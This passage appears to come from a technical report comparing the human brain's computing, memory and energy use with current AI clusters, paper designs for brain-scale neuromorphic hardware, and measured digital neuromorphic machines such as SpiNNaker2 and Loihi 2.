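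Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Training Google's PaLM language model in 2022 took more than the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing, but the model did not transform the world. The lowest anchor, taken literally, was therefore too low, as Cotra had expected. The higher anchors could still be right. At its rated speed, one of the largest AI clusters of 2026 does 10^24 operations in under eight minutes, but would take more than a trillion years to do 10^41.

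### A current chip and a current cluster

That cluster is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it can do 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second and that its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts. The cluster contains about 440,000 Nvidia processors of the generation before Rubin.

| | Brain | One Rubin processor | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events | 1.75 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
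| Stored connections | about 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^11 | about 10^17 |
| Energy per operation | 1 to 1,250 fJ | 143 fJ | 430 fJ |
| Power | 20 W | 2,500 W | 946 MW |

The machines' operations are 8-bit, with no zeros skipped, and each stored connection takes one byte. Rubin's power figure is its share of a 100-megawatt data centre's power.

Hardware has passed Carlsmith's estimates of the processing speed needed to match the brain. One Nvidia Rubin GPU performs 17 times the 10^15 operations a second that he thought would probably be enough, and the Colossus 2 supercomputer exceeds even his cautious figure of 10^21.

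Memory lags behind speed in current AI hardware. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 350 Rubin chips, which would draw about 870 kilowatts. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, Colossus 2 has the speed of two million brains but the memory of only about a thousand. AI companies buy chips with this balance of speed and memory because each stored weight serves many users at once.

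The energy comparison depends on how one rates the chip. Frank and Edwards used 253 femtojoules per operation for the H100, although its rated power and speed give 177. They may have assumed that the chip draws 1,000 watts, which would give 253. Without the shortcut for multiplications by zero, the H100 uses about 350 femtojoules per operation, or 12 times the 29 they used for the brain.

Rubin uses only 5 times as much energy per operation as the brain uses per synaptic event, even with the rest of the data centre included. If the brain has 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15, each event takes 290 femtojoules, and Rubin is already twice as efficient as the brain. These comparisons leave out the energy needed to fetch a weight for every operation, which would make a chip running one brain-like network much less efficient than its rating.

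Whether the brain communicates more than a rack of processors, litre for litre, depends on what counts as a message. A rack of 72 Rubin processors fills about 1.4 cubic metres, and the links between them can carry 216 terabytes a second, or about 0.15 terabytes a second per litre. At 0.7 spikes a second each, the brain's 86 billion neurons send about 60 billion spikes a second. If each spike counts as a five-byte address, that is about 0.2 terabytes a second per litre, slightly more than the rack. But each spike branches to reach a thousand or more synapses, and Boahen argued that this branching gives the brain its advantage. Counting one byte for each arrival, the brain delivers over 50 terabytes a second per litre, about 350 times as much as the rack.

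### Whether AI needs brain-like hardware

AI seems to be advancing without hardware comparable to the brain. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They run on conventional digital chips, and Epoch AI notes that such chips power every frontier AI product. These chips have no spiking neurons and no separate circuit for each connection. The models are also smaller than the brain by the usual comparison of weights to synapses. The largest model in NVIDIA's comparisons for Rubin has 10 trillion weights, a tenth of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses.

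If a machine can do expert work without matching the brain's storage, efficiency or wiring, then knowing when hardware will catch up on those measures does little to predict when AI will become capable. This is a serious objection to treating the brain as a target for hardware. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that hardware would match the brain at about the same time as AI became capable.

The usual objection is that conventional chips match the brain by brute force, and that this cannot continue. The Colossus 2 data center draws as much power as 47 million brains. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an even larger site in New Carlisle has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.

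Most of the recent growth in computing capacity has come from using more power. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. So each year computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold, power 2.3-fold, and efficiency 43%. If power kept growing at that rate, a single site would draw about 65 gigawatts by late 2031, more than the peak demand of New York state. Long before then, growth would probably have to slow, spread over many more sites, or depend more on efficiency.

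Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of owning an AI chip. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip itself cost $30,000. A brain-like chip that used no power would save less than 10% of that total. To compete, it would also have to be cheap and easy to program, unless the buyer could not get enough power.

Comparing a cluster's power with a brain's also leaves out how much work the cluster does. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. A Rubin uses that much in just under four minutes, but it can serve many users in that time, and some of them may receive work that would take a person a day. Whether AI uses more energy than a person for the same job therefore depends on the job and on how many users share the chip.

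Sharing hardware doesn't help a robot or an implant, which has to carry its own and run on a few watts. At Rubin's efficiency, 20 watts supports about 1.4 × 10^14 operations a second, a little more than Moravec's 1998 figure for the whole brain. A proportional share of the chip's memory is 2.3 gigabytes, enough for one in 43,000 of the brain's synapses.

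## Design studies: brain-scale machines worked out on paper

Conventional chips have reached the brain's speed, but not its storage or its low power. Some engineers have calculated how a different kind of machine might do better. Three of their designs include enough numbers to check: a 2005 grid of molecular switches, a 2013 silicon cortex built from flash-memory transistors, and a dendrite-based chip that Boahen proposed in 2022. All three use physically mapped computing, in which each connection of the network has its own circuit, and use the physics of the devices to do the arithmetic.

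A paper design can show that a machine is consistent with known physical laws, but not that a factory could make its parts reliably, that anyone could program it, or that it would do anything useful.

### CrossNets

In 2005 Likharev's group at Stony Brook University expected ordinary chips to stop improving at around 10 nanometres, because tiny errors in a transistor's dimensions would shift its threshold voltage too much. In *CMOL CrossNets*, Lee, Ma and Likharev proposed keeping conventional transistors for the cell bodies of artificial neurons and putting everything else in a much finer layer on top. In this layer, two sets of parallel nanowires cross at right angles. One set serves as axons and the other as dendrites, and a molecule at each crossing acts as a synapse.

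Pins connect the transistors to the nanowires. The designers rotated the wire grid slightly relative to the pin grid so that each pin meets a different wire. The methods for printing such fine wires cannot align them accurately with the layer beneath, but this layout does not require precise alignment.

Each molecule contains a single-electron transistor and a trap that can hold one extra electron. While the trap is empty, Coulomb blockade keeps the transistor from conducting. A high enough voltage between the two wires pushes an electron into the trap, and its charge lifts the blockade and connects the wires. A low enough voltage empties the trap. When an axon wire carries a signal, current flows through every conducting switch along it, and the currents that reach the same dendrite wire add up, as in Mead's circuits.

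The density depends on the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one wire to the next. Lee and colleagues chose 3 nanometres because tunnelling between the wires becomes a problem at about 1.5 nanometres even in a vacuum, and real insulators block it less well. With wires 6 nanometres apart, each crossing takes up 36 square nanometres, which gives 2.8 × 10^12 crossings per square centimetre. The group used a round figure of 10^12.

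The speed depends on how much heat the chip can shed. At 1 volt, a switch with a resistance of 10^10 ohms uses 10^-10 watts, so 10^12 of them use 100 watts, a little more per square centimetre than an H100. The response time is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance of each switch's share of the wire, which the group put at about 10^-18 farads:

10^10 × 10^-18 = 10^-8 seconds, or 10 nanoseconds.

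That is about a million times faster than a biological network. The capacitance looks too low, since 12 nanometres of wire at the group's own figure of 0.3 attofarads per nanometre comes to 3.6 attofarads. The response time would then be 36 nanoseconds, which is still very fast.

A cortex-scale system would measure about 30 × 30 centimetres, or 900 square centimetres. Its total power depends on the resistance of the switches.

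| | 100 W/cm² | 1 W/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of a switch | 10^10 ohms | 10^12 ohms |
| Response time | 10 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Speed compared with biology | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Total power | 90 kilowatts | 900 watts |

Even the slower version uses 45 times as much power as the brain, but it runs 10,000 times faster. In both versions, a switch uses about 1 attojoule per response, or 240 kT, which is well above the 63 kT needed for reliable switching despite thermal noise.

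Whether the system would match the cortex depends on what counts as a synapse. A switch is either on or off, but many tasks need finer weights. The group therefore replaced each switch with a 4 × 4 array, which allows 33 levels, and used four arrays per connection. A neuron with 2,500 connections takes 160,000 switches. At the full density of 2.8 × 10^12, the system would have about 16 billion neurons, as many as the cortex. It would have about 39 trillion connections, a quarter of Tang and colleagues' estimate for the neocortex.

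### Tolerating random switches

Electrons tunnel at random, so a voltage cannot force a molecular switch to change at a particular moment. It only sets the rate at which the switch turns on or off:

rate = Γ₀ exp(±e(V − S)/kT),

where V is the voltage across the switch, and Γ₀ and S are constants that depend on the device. The plus sign is for turning on and the minus sign for turning off. At room temperature, every extra 26 millivolts makes the switch turn on 2.7 times as fast.

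This steep dependence lets the control circuits change one switch without disturbing the rest. They apply half the required voltage to each of its two wires, with opposite signs, so the chosen switch receives the full voltage and the others on those wires receive half. If the full voltage is 1 volt, the chosen switch turns on about 250 million times as fast as those others. Accidental changes still happen, but in a 33-level weight one wrong switch shifts the value by only one level. Some networks need even less precision. In networks that recall stored patterns, weights with only three levels reduced capacity by about 30%.

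Background charge would add another kind of error by making S vary from one molecule to the next. Likharev had earlier estimated that it would badly affect about one in 1,000 devices with 1-nanometre islands. That failure rate would ruin a processor, but the group had calculated that memories of this type could work with a few percent of their switches broken.

### A face in a crowd

The group's example of an early use was finding a face in a crowd. A 4-megapixel image divides into about 4,000 panels of 32 × 32 pixels. Each panel gets its own network with four layers of about 1,000 cells, and together the networks fit on 0.6 square centimetres. The chip shifts the image one pixel at a time so that each network checks every possible position. With 1,024 positions at 100 nanoseconds each, the search takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

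Lee and colleagues estimated that a digital processor doing 30 billion operations a second would need three hours for the same search. They counted about 16 million operations per layer. Connecting 1,000 cells to 1,000 others takes only a million multiplications, so the time should have been about 10 minutes. At its rated speed, one Nvidia Rubin processor could now do the search in about 2 milliseconds, but it would draw 2,500 watts, compared with about 6 watts for the proposed chip.

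The group also speculated that a cortex-scale system could eventually teach itself by interacting with its environment, several orders of magnitude faster than an animal. At a million times biological speed, 18 years of experience would take less than 10 minutes. But physical events would still happen at their normal pace, so the extra speed would help mainly with simulated or recorded experience.

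### What became of the molecular switch

Two years later, Likharev and Strukov, in *Prospects for the Development of Digital CMOL Circuits*, reported that researchers had made single-electron transistors from molecules, but had made complete, working switches only in metal, at low temperature. One difficulty was attaching the top wire, because metal atoms tended to drift into the layer of molecules as the wire formed. Likharev and Strukov expected the first circuits to use metal oxides, with molecules or some other device taking over in about 2015. They forecast a half-pitch of 3 nanometres by 2028.

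Nobody appears to have made the molecular switches in quantity since then. Researchers have instead built crossbars from memristors, devices that keep their resistance after a voltage changes it. The wires are also behind schedule. The most closely spaced wires in the industry's planned "2.1 nm" process have a half-pitch of 10 nanometres, which allows only about a tenth as many crossings in the same area.

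Ordinary chips, however, kept improving for longer than the group expected. Likharev and Strukov thought that progress in silicon would slow drastically during the 2010s and warned that extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints chips by reflecting very short-wavelength light off a patterned mask, might never be practical. Chipmakers have used it in production since about 2019.

### Hasler and Marr's silicon cortex

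In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013), Jennifer Hasler and Bo Marr wanted to reach the scale of the brain without any new kind of device. They based their synapse on the floating-gate transistor used in flash memory, which has an extra gate sealed inside the insulator. Charge can stay on this gate for ten years or more and controls how much current the transistor passes, so one transistor can store a weight and produce the synapse's current. With some additional circuitry at the edge of the array, the transistor can also adjust its weight according to the timing of spikes.

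Floating gates also help with the mismatch that spoiled Mead's early retina chips. Engineers can set a floating gate to within 0.1 millivolts, which makes the current accurate to better than 1%.

Hasler and Marr estimated the machine's size from existing chips. In a 350-nanometre process, about 8 neurons fit on a square millimetre, including their synapses, dendrites and local wiring. Shrinking everything to 10 nanometres fits 35² times as many in the same area, or about 4 million on a 2 × 2 centimetre chip, though they assumed 3 million. A brain with 10^15 synapses, at 1,000 per neuron, would then need about 300,000 chips. With 30 chips stacked in each package and 100 packages on each board, the machine would need 100 boards and fit in a small rack. They estimated that the silicon would cost $20 million.

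The chips would have a total area of 120 square metres, over 1,000 times that of a CrossNets cortex. Part of the difference arises because Hasler and Marr's group had already built a chip, while the CrossNets estimate started from the spacing of the wires, with no working chip on which to measure the room needed for other parts. The group's chip had 30,000 synapses of 133 square micrometres each, and scaling those down to a 10-nanometre process gives about 110 square metres for 10^15 synapses. Hasler and Marr expected a synapse to shrink eventually to 30 × 30 nanometres, and at that size 10^15 synapses would cover only 0.9 square metres.

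### The energy of computing

Hasler and Marr measured computing in MACs (multiply-accumulates), each of which is one multiplication and one addition. They assumed that a dendrite does something like wordspotting, the task of recognising a word from a sequence of sounds. A digital computer would need about 10 million MACs a second to do this for one neuron, or 10^19 for 10^12 neurons. (The paper gives a total of 10^20, ten times what its own figures imply.)

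In their analog dendrite, the energy for the equivalent of one MAC is

½ × C × (10 millivolts) × V,

where C is the capacitance at one point on the dendrite and V is the supply voltage. With 1 picofarad and 2.5 volts, this comes to 12.5 femtojoules. With smaller capacitances and a supply of 0.18 volts, close to that of a nerve cell, they expected about 0.02 femtojoules. At that energy, 10^19 MACs a second would take about 220 watts, 11 times the brain's power.

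Reducing the capacitance also makes the circuit noisier. Hasler and Marr estimated that a signal is about 400 times as large as the thermal noise at 1 picofarad, but only about 13 times as large at 1 femtofarad. They accepted this because they believed that biological neurons work with similar levels of noise.

The energy figure also depends on a generous way of counting. Hasler and Marr credited the circuit with the MACs a digital computer would need to do wordspotting, although the circuit does not multiply anything. If the dendrite's only useful function is to add up weighted inputs, the count falls by a factor of 11. If a computer has to solve the dendrite's electrical equations in detail, the count rises about 45-fold. The circuit uses the same power in each case, so its advantage over digital hardware depends on how much of a dendrite's behaviour matters.

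Digital chips have also improved more than Hasler and Marr expected. They thought digital 8-bit arithmetic would level off at about 6 picojoules per MAC, while ordinary analog multiplication took 0.1 to 1 picojoule. Nvidia's Rubin uses about 0.29 picojoules per 8-bit MAC, including the energy used by the rest of the data centre. That is about a twentieth of the limit they expected for digital and within their range for analog.

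### Keeping signals local

To account for the energy used in communication, Hasler and Marr estimated the energy needed to send one spike over various distances and assumed that the whole machine would produce 10^12 spikes a second.

| Destination | Energy per spike | Power if every spike went there |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | 0.12 picojoules | 0.12 watts |
| Neighbouring chip | 31 picojoules | 31 watts |
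| Elsewhere on the board | 2,000 picojoules | 2,000 watts |
| Another board | about 128,000 picojoules | 128,000 watts |

If the machine can use 1 watt for messages across a board and another for messages between boards, only one spike in 2,000 can travel across a board and about one in 100,000 can leave it. Hasler and Marr thought this was reasonable because over 90% of cortical neurons send signals to nearby cells. But a board would hold only 1% of the brain, and if even a tenth of the spikes had to reach another board, communication would take nearly 13 kilowatts. Their limits therefore allow much less long-distance communication than the brain's own connections do.

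More efficient links have since relaxed this limit. Nvidia's link between neighbouring chips uses 190 femtojoules per bit, about 165 times less than Hasler and Marr assumed.

They also argued against keeping synapse data in separate memory chips. Sending an 8-bit address to a neighbouring memory chip and getting another back takes 0.5 nanojoules, so doing this for every spike would use 500 watts. This is an argument for compute-in-memory, where the array that stores the weights also does the arithmetic.

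Nobody appears to have built the silicon cortex. Hasler and Marr thought the industry would very likely make 10-nanometre floating-gate devices, but flash-memory manufacturers stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nanometres and began stacking them instead. The number of chips it would need now seems less of an obstacle, since Colossus 2 contains about 440,000 processors.

### Boahen's dendrites

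Boahen's 2022 design reduces the number of signals. In an ordinary artificial network, a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In Boahen's alternative, dendrocentric learning, a stretch of dendrite responds only when its inputs arrive in a certain order. A synapse's position along the dendrite replaces its weight.

The idea comes from real dendrites, which respond more strongly to signals that arrive in order from tip to stem than to signals in the reverse order, according to Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022). Boahen's computer model responds to only one sequence.

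The model is a chain of 20 segments, each 3 micrometres long with one synapse. The voltage at a synapse can stay low or jump to a high plateau. A spike at the tip starts a plateau there, and each further spike, 7 milliseconds after the last, carries the plateau one segment closer to the stem. If the spikes come in the wrong order, the plateau does not reach the stem. To make the model this selective, Boahen gave it nearly four times the sodium channel density of an earlier model that reproduced measurements of thin dendrites. The density at the start of an axon is about 20 times higher than Boahen's value, so his value is biologically possible, but real dendrites may be less selective.

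Signals can each carry more information if their order matters. For example, there are about 9 billion ways to choose five of 100 neurons and put them in order. Specifying one of these in binary takes 34 digits, about half of which would be 1s, so five ordered signals can replace about 17 binary signals. However, the ordered code needs 100 wires instead of 34.

Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Mind in the machine* reports a much larger saving, a 400-fold cut in the number of signals in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Based on the figures in StatNano (2022), GPT-3 has the equivalent of 8.3 million neurons in 384 layers, or about 21,600 per layer. If half of them are normally active, a 400-fold cut leaves about 27 signals per layer. Counting both which units signal and in what order, these can carry about 390 bits, whereas 21,600 on-or-off units can carry 21,600 bits. Most of the saving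 therefore requires the network to work with far less information passing between layers. Nobody has demonstrated this for a language model of that size.

### GPT-3 on a phone

Boahen aimed to run a network like GPT-3 on a smartphone. The estimate started from a Pixel 4 phone, which takes 0.34 seconds to process 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with BERT, a language model with 109 million weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Boahen assumed 4,096 tokens, so the same phone would need about 290 minutes, a rate of about 10 words a minute. At a conversational rate of 150 words a minute, the phone would draw about 149 watts and drain its battery in 4.2 minutes. A 400-fold reduction would lower the power to about 0.4 watts.

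The calculation scales up the arithmetic but leaves out the memory. At one byte each, GPT-3's weights take 175 gigabytes, far more than a phone's working memory. A dendrocentric chip also could not load those weights and run them. Someone would first have to train a network that uses the order of signals and performs as well as GPT-3.

Software has since reached much the same goal on ordinary hardware. In 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights that runs on a phone and scores far higher than GPT-3 on standard tests.

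### The ferroelectric transistor

The proposed hardware uses a ferroelectric, a material with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage pulse can reverse. The polarisation stays reversed after the pulse ends. In a ferroelectric transistor, the polarisation of a layer of this material between the gate and the channel affects how easily the transistor turns on. Boahen proposed dividing the gate into a row of five smaller gates. Pulses arriving in order from one end of the row to the other would reverse the polarisation along its whole length and turn the transistor on. StatNano reports that the device would be 1.5 micrometres long and stand in for 15 micrometres of dendrite.

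Boahen, the electrical engineer Philip Wong and their students presented an experimental version with three gates in December 2023. The group worked with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, and the device detected sequences of microsecond-long pulses, according to StatNano (2023). Stanford University's *Dendrite-Inspired Multi-Gate FeFET for Spatiotemporal Sequence Discrimination in 3D Neuromorphic Systems* reports a 100-fold difference in signal between sequences, in an unmodified 28-nanometre process. If the signal is the current below the threshold, the order of the pulses shifted the threshold by at least 120 millivolts. A single trapped electron typically shifts it by about 2 millivolts in ordinary 28-nanometre transistors.

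This is good evidence that one transistor can detect order. A brain-scale machine would also need to stack such transistors in many layers. If each synapse is 300 nanometres long, and assuming a width of 100 nanometres, 10^14 synapses would cover 3 square metres, which would take about 7,500 layers of 4 square centimetres each. Wong told Stanford Medicine Magazine that how to build the devices in three dimensions was still an open question, but he saw no fundamental obstacle. He expected the stack to produce less heat than an ordinary one because its wires carry brief pulses instead of constant voltages. Boahen thought a complete chip was probably about a decade away.

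Later work has developed parts of the idea separately. *Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors* (2025) describes another transistor with several gates, in which the strength of the pulses matters. Its ferroelectric layer responds nonlinearly to each input, as a dendrite can, and the channel underneath acts as the cell body. The device model is based on three gates, and the larger networks are simulated. In *DendroNN*, Krausse, Su and colleagues (2026) built a neural network based on detecting sequences, designed to classify the streams of events that some sensors produce.

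### Yield, programming and learning

The designs rely on different parts, and nobody has tested any of them at the scale of a brain.

| | CrossNets | Hasler and Marr | Boahen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | group of molecular switches | one floating-gate transistor | one gate of a ferroelectric transistor |
| Planned spacing of synaptic devices | 6 nm | 30 nm | about 300 nm |
| Long-distance signals | not in the energy estimate | very rare | few signals, short wires in a stack |
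| What learning changes | which switches are on | charge on floating gates | order of inputs |
| Hardware behind the design | single-electron transistors made from molecules | chip with 30,000 synapses | transistor with three gates |

Of these designs, CrossNets had the riskiest yield. Likharev and Strukov forecast that only 0.03% of switches would be faulty by 2028, which would still leave about 270 billion faulty switches in a cortex-scale system. Most of their group's work on faults concerned switches that never turn on. A switch that never turns off is worse, because it keeps adding current to its dendrite, and one broken wire can disable many switches at once. Floating-gate and ferroelectric transistors are made with existing manufacturing processes, so their yield is less risky, at least in a single layer.

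Programming a machine this large is slow even if every part works. One way to train a CrossNet is to train an ordinary network in software and then copy its weights to the chip by selecting pairs of cells in turn. If each square centimetre sets one switch per microsecond, copying takes 11 days. Hasler and Marr calculated that loading 10^15 weights into their machine would take 10.4 kilowatts for communication alone if done in 15 minutes, or 109 watts if done over a day. They concluded that the machine had to keep its weights without power and would have to learn most of them itself.

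Learning is the least developed part of these designs. CrossNets could in principle use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Boahen's design cannot use it so directly, because the order of two inputs to a dendrite cannot change slightly. Changing the order in hardware also requires switches that connect different wires to the gates, and these would take up space and use energy.

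Hasler and Marr wrote that it was still an open question how networks of spiking neurons with realistic dendrites should learn. They thought the largest hurdle was probably finding out which of the brain's computations are efficient and useful enough to copy, rather than building the hardware.

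## Measurements of large digital machines that run neural models in parallel

The paper designs depend on analog devices that nobody has assembled at the scale of a brain. Several groups have instead built large neuromorphic machines from ordinary digital circuits. Like the brain, these machines keep memory beside the circuits that use it and communicate by spikes. Each circuit is fast enough to simulate many neurons in turn, so the machines don't need a separate circuit for every neuron.

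### How a digital neuromorphic chip works

Groups in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker2, the successor to Furber's SpiNNaker. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe a chip with 152 small processor cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory. Each core simulates a group of neurons in software and stores the weights of their incoming synapses.

A timer wakes all the cores at the start of each time step, which usually lasts 1 millisecond. Each core first processes the spikes that arrived during the previous step. A spike is a small packet containing the 32-bit address of the neuron that fired. The core looks up which of its own neurons receive input from that neuron and adds the weight of each synapse to the target's input. It then updates its neurons one at a time and sends a packet for each one that fires.

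Time-multiplexing works because electronics is much faster than neurons. A core running at 300 MHz has 300,000 clock cycles per millisecond, or about 290 for each of 1,024 neurons.

A router in the middle of the SpiNNaker2 chip forwards the packets. One entry in its table can cover a group of addresses and list several destinations, and the router copies a packet only where the routes divide. This resembles a branching axon, so Boahen's criticism of point-to-point networks does not apply to SpiNNaker2.

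Intel's Loihi 2 uses the same scheme, but with circuits designed for neurons instead of general-purpose processors. It has no fixed timer. According to *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), every core waits at the end of each step for the slowest core or the busiest link. A Loihi machine can therefore run faster than real time when activity is low, but one overloaded core slows all the others.

SpiNNaker2 uses energy even when its neurons are silent. It draws 0.24 watts with every core asleep and 1.25 watts with every core busy. Scholze and colleagues measured the effect with a network of 7,859 neurons that recognises hand gestures from a camera. At low voltage and half speed, the chip needed 3 seconds to process 1 second of input and used 2.0 joules. At full speed, it kept up with the input and used 1.0 joule. It used the least energy, 0.74 joules, when each core sped up only when it received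 many spikes.

### Designed capacity and networks actually run

Builders usually describe their machines by the number of neurons they can hold.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM, 2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.065 W |
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2,600 W |
| DarwinWafer (Zhejiang, 2025) | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 43 | 100 W |
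| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang, 2025) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,200 to 12,000 | 20 W |

Hala Point has about 1/75 as many neurons as the brain but at most 1/780 as many synapses. All four machines reach high neuron counts partly by allowing each neuron few connections.

On SpiNNaker2, the more synapses each neuron has, the fewer neurons a chip can hold. Scholze and colleagues give the capacity as more than 150,000 neurons per chip, which leaves each neuron about 128 bytes for its state, synapses and share of the program. If each neuron had 3,900 synapses of one byte each, a realistic number for the cortex, the chip could hold only about 5,000 neurons. Up to 8 gigabytes of external memory would help, but the software for spiking networks does not support it yet.

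In a 2014 IBM demonstration, a single TrueNorth chip detected people and vehicles in real time in video at 30 frames a second, using 63 milliwatts.

Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, consists of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Intel says the machine can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than biological neurons. Each chip holds up to a million neurons (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, *Neuromorphic Computing*, 2023), but it fits far fewer when it reproduces real brain wiring. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the mapped brain of a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 chips. Each chip held about 1% of its rated number of neurons and 4% as many synapses as a chip in Hala Point. The fly's connections are irregular, and some neurons have far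 more of them than a core can easily store.

Darwin Monkey contains 960 Darwin3 chips. Pereira (2025) writes in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* that it simulates billions of neurons using about as much power as a household. Its builders at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab have also put fewer of the same chips on a wafer, and that system is better documented.

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips. Normally the factory cuts it up, and engineers connect the chips through circuit boards, whose links are slower and use more energy than wires on silicon. Wafer-scale integration keeps these links on silicon. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) bonded 64 Darwin3 chips to a 30-centimetre wafer that carries the wiring between them. They tested the chips first so that a faulty one would not spoil the wafer. Heat during assembly bends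 such a wafer, which would break rigid connections to a circuit board, so they pressed it against spring-loaded pins. Cooling was easy because 100 watts spread over a whole wafer is only about 0.14 watts per square centimetre.

The largest network in the paper uses 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses to represent a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. It occupied 32 of the chips and used about 13% of their rated capacity for neurons and 16% for synapses. The group reports a correlation of 0.645 between the network's connections and the biological map. This measures how faithfully they copied the wiring, not whether the activity was realistic. They don't report how fast the network ran relative to a real brain.

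The newest large machine is JUBIS, a SpiNNaker2 system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that it has 656,640 cores, or 4,320 chips. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it could hold about 650 million neurons with very few synapses each. Its maker, Sparxity, markets it for optimisation and machine learning as well as brain models. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes plans for a full-scale SpiNNaker2 with 70,000 chips, which could hold about 10 billion neurons at the same number of neurons per chip.

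### One model on many machines

The fairest comparison of these machines with ordinary computers comes from a model of the cortex that many groups have run. It represents the cortex under about 1 square millimetre of the brain's surface, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons fire about three times a second on average, roughly 20 times Lennie's estimate of the average rate in the human cortex.

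*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) describes the first run of the full model on SpiNNaker, then the largest network simulated on that hardware. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reports running the model in real time on the same kind of chips by dividing the work among the cores differently. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects these and later results.

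| | Manufacturing process | Speed compared with biology | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 130 nm | 0.05 times | 4,400 nJ |
| Nvidia V100, 2018 | 12 nm | 0.5 times | 470 nJ |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 130 nm | 1 times | 601 nJ |
| Server with two AMD processors, 2022 | 7 nm | 1.5 times | 330 nJ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023 | 5 nm | 3.7 times | 74 nJ |
| 35 FPGA boards, 2023 | 28 nm | 20 times | 48 nJ |

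(An FPGA is a chip whose digital circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory.)

The SpiNNaker machine in the 2019 run had 12 boards with 10,368 cores, or about seven neurons per core. The energy per event implies a power of about 580 watts. A single gaming card later did the same work almost four times as fast with an eighth of the energy, but it had the advantage of a much newer manufacturing process. Senk and colleagues found that dedicated hardware does better than ordinary processors made with a similar process. They expected SpiNNaker2 to use about a tenth of the energy of the original, which would be 60 nanojoules per event, slightly less than the gaming card.

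A clear weakness of GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in this test is the time they take to start tasks. The model needs an update for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and one common program starts four tasks on the GPU for each update. Starting a task takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so each update takes at least 10 microseconds, and the program cannot run more than about 10 times faster than biology, however quickly the GPU does the arithmetic. The FPGA boards avoid this delay.

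All of these machines use far more energy per synaptic event than the brain. Senk and colleagues quote 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain, so even the FPGA boards use 60,000 to 2.5 million times as much.

### Claimed gains over GPUs

Larger advantages over GPUs appear in comparisons of rated performance. A table by Katti and colleagues lists 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Loihi 2 and 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, but they are based on different amounts of skipped work. The H100's rating is based on skipping half the multiplications. Intel measured Hala Point on a network with only a tenth of the possible connections and about a tenth of the neurons active at a time. If Intel counted every operation that a full network would have needed, the chips carried out only about 1% of them, or 0.15 trillion per second per watt, compared with 2.8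 trillion for the H100 without skipping.

Skipping computations is a real saving if the sparse network performs its task as well as a full one. Intel's test cannot show whether it does, because the input was random noise.

The table's SpiNNaker2 figure, 6.4 trillion operations per second per watt, also needs correcting. The table lists a chip area of 8.76 square millimetres, but the finished chip measures 102, so at least part of the row probably describes a prototype. Scholze and colleagues measured 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on the finished chip, nearly the same as the H100 without skipping. This is good for a 22-nanometre process, but it applies only when all the weights fit in the chip's 20 megabytes of memory.

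Efficiency also depends on batch size, the number of inputs that a chip processes together. GPUs save energy by reusing weights across a batch, so they are much less efficient when they must process a single input immediately. Intel's rating does not depend on batches, which is an advantage for a robot. SpiNNaker2's arithmetic units, like GPUs, work best on many inputs at once. In layers that connect every input to every output, they reached only 16% to 19% of their capacity, because the calculation used one of the four rows of multipliers.

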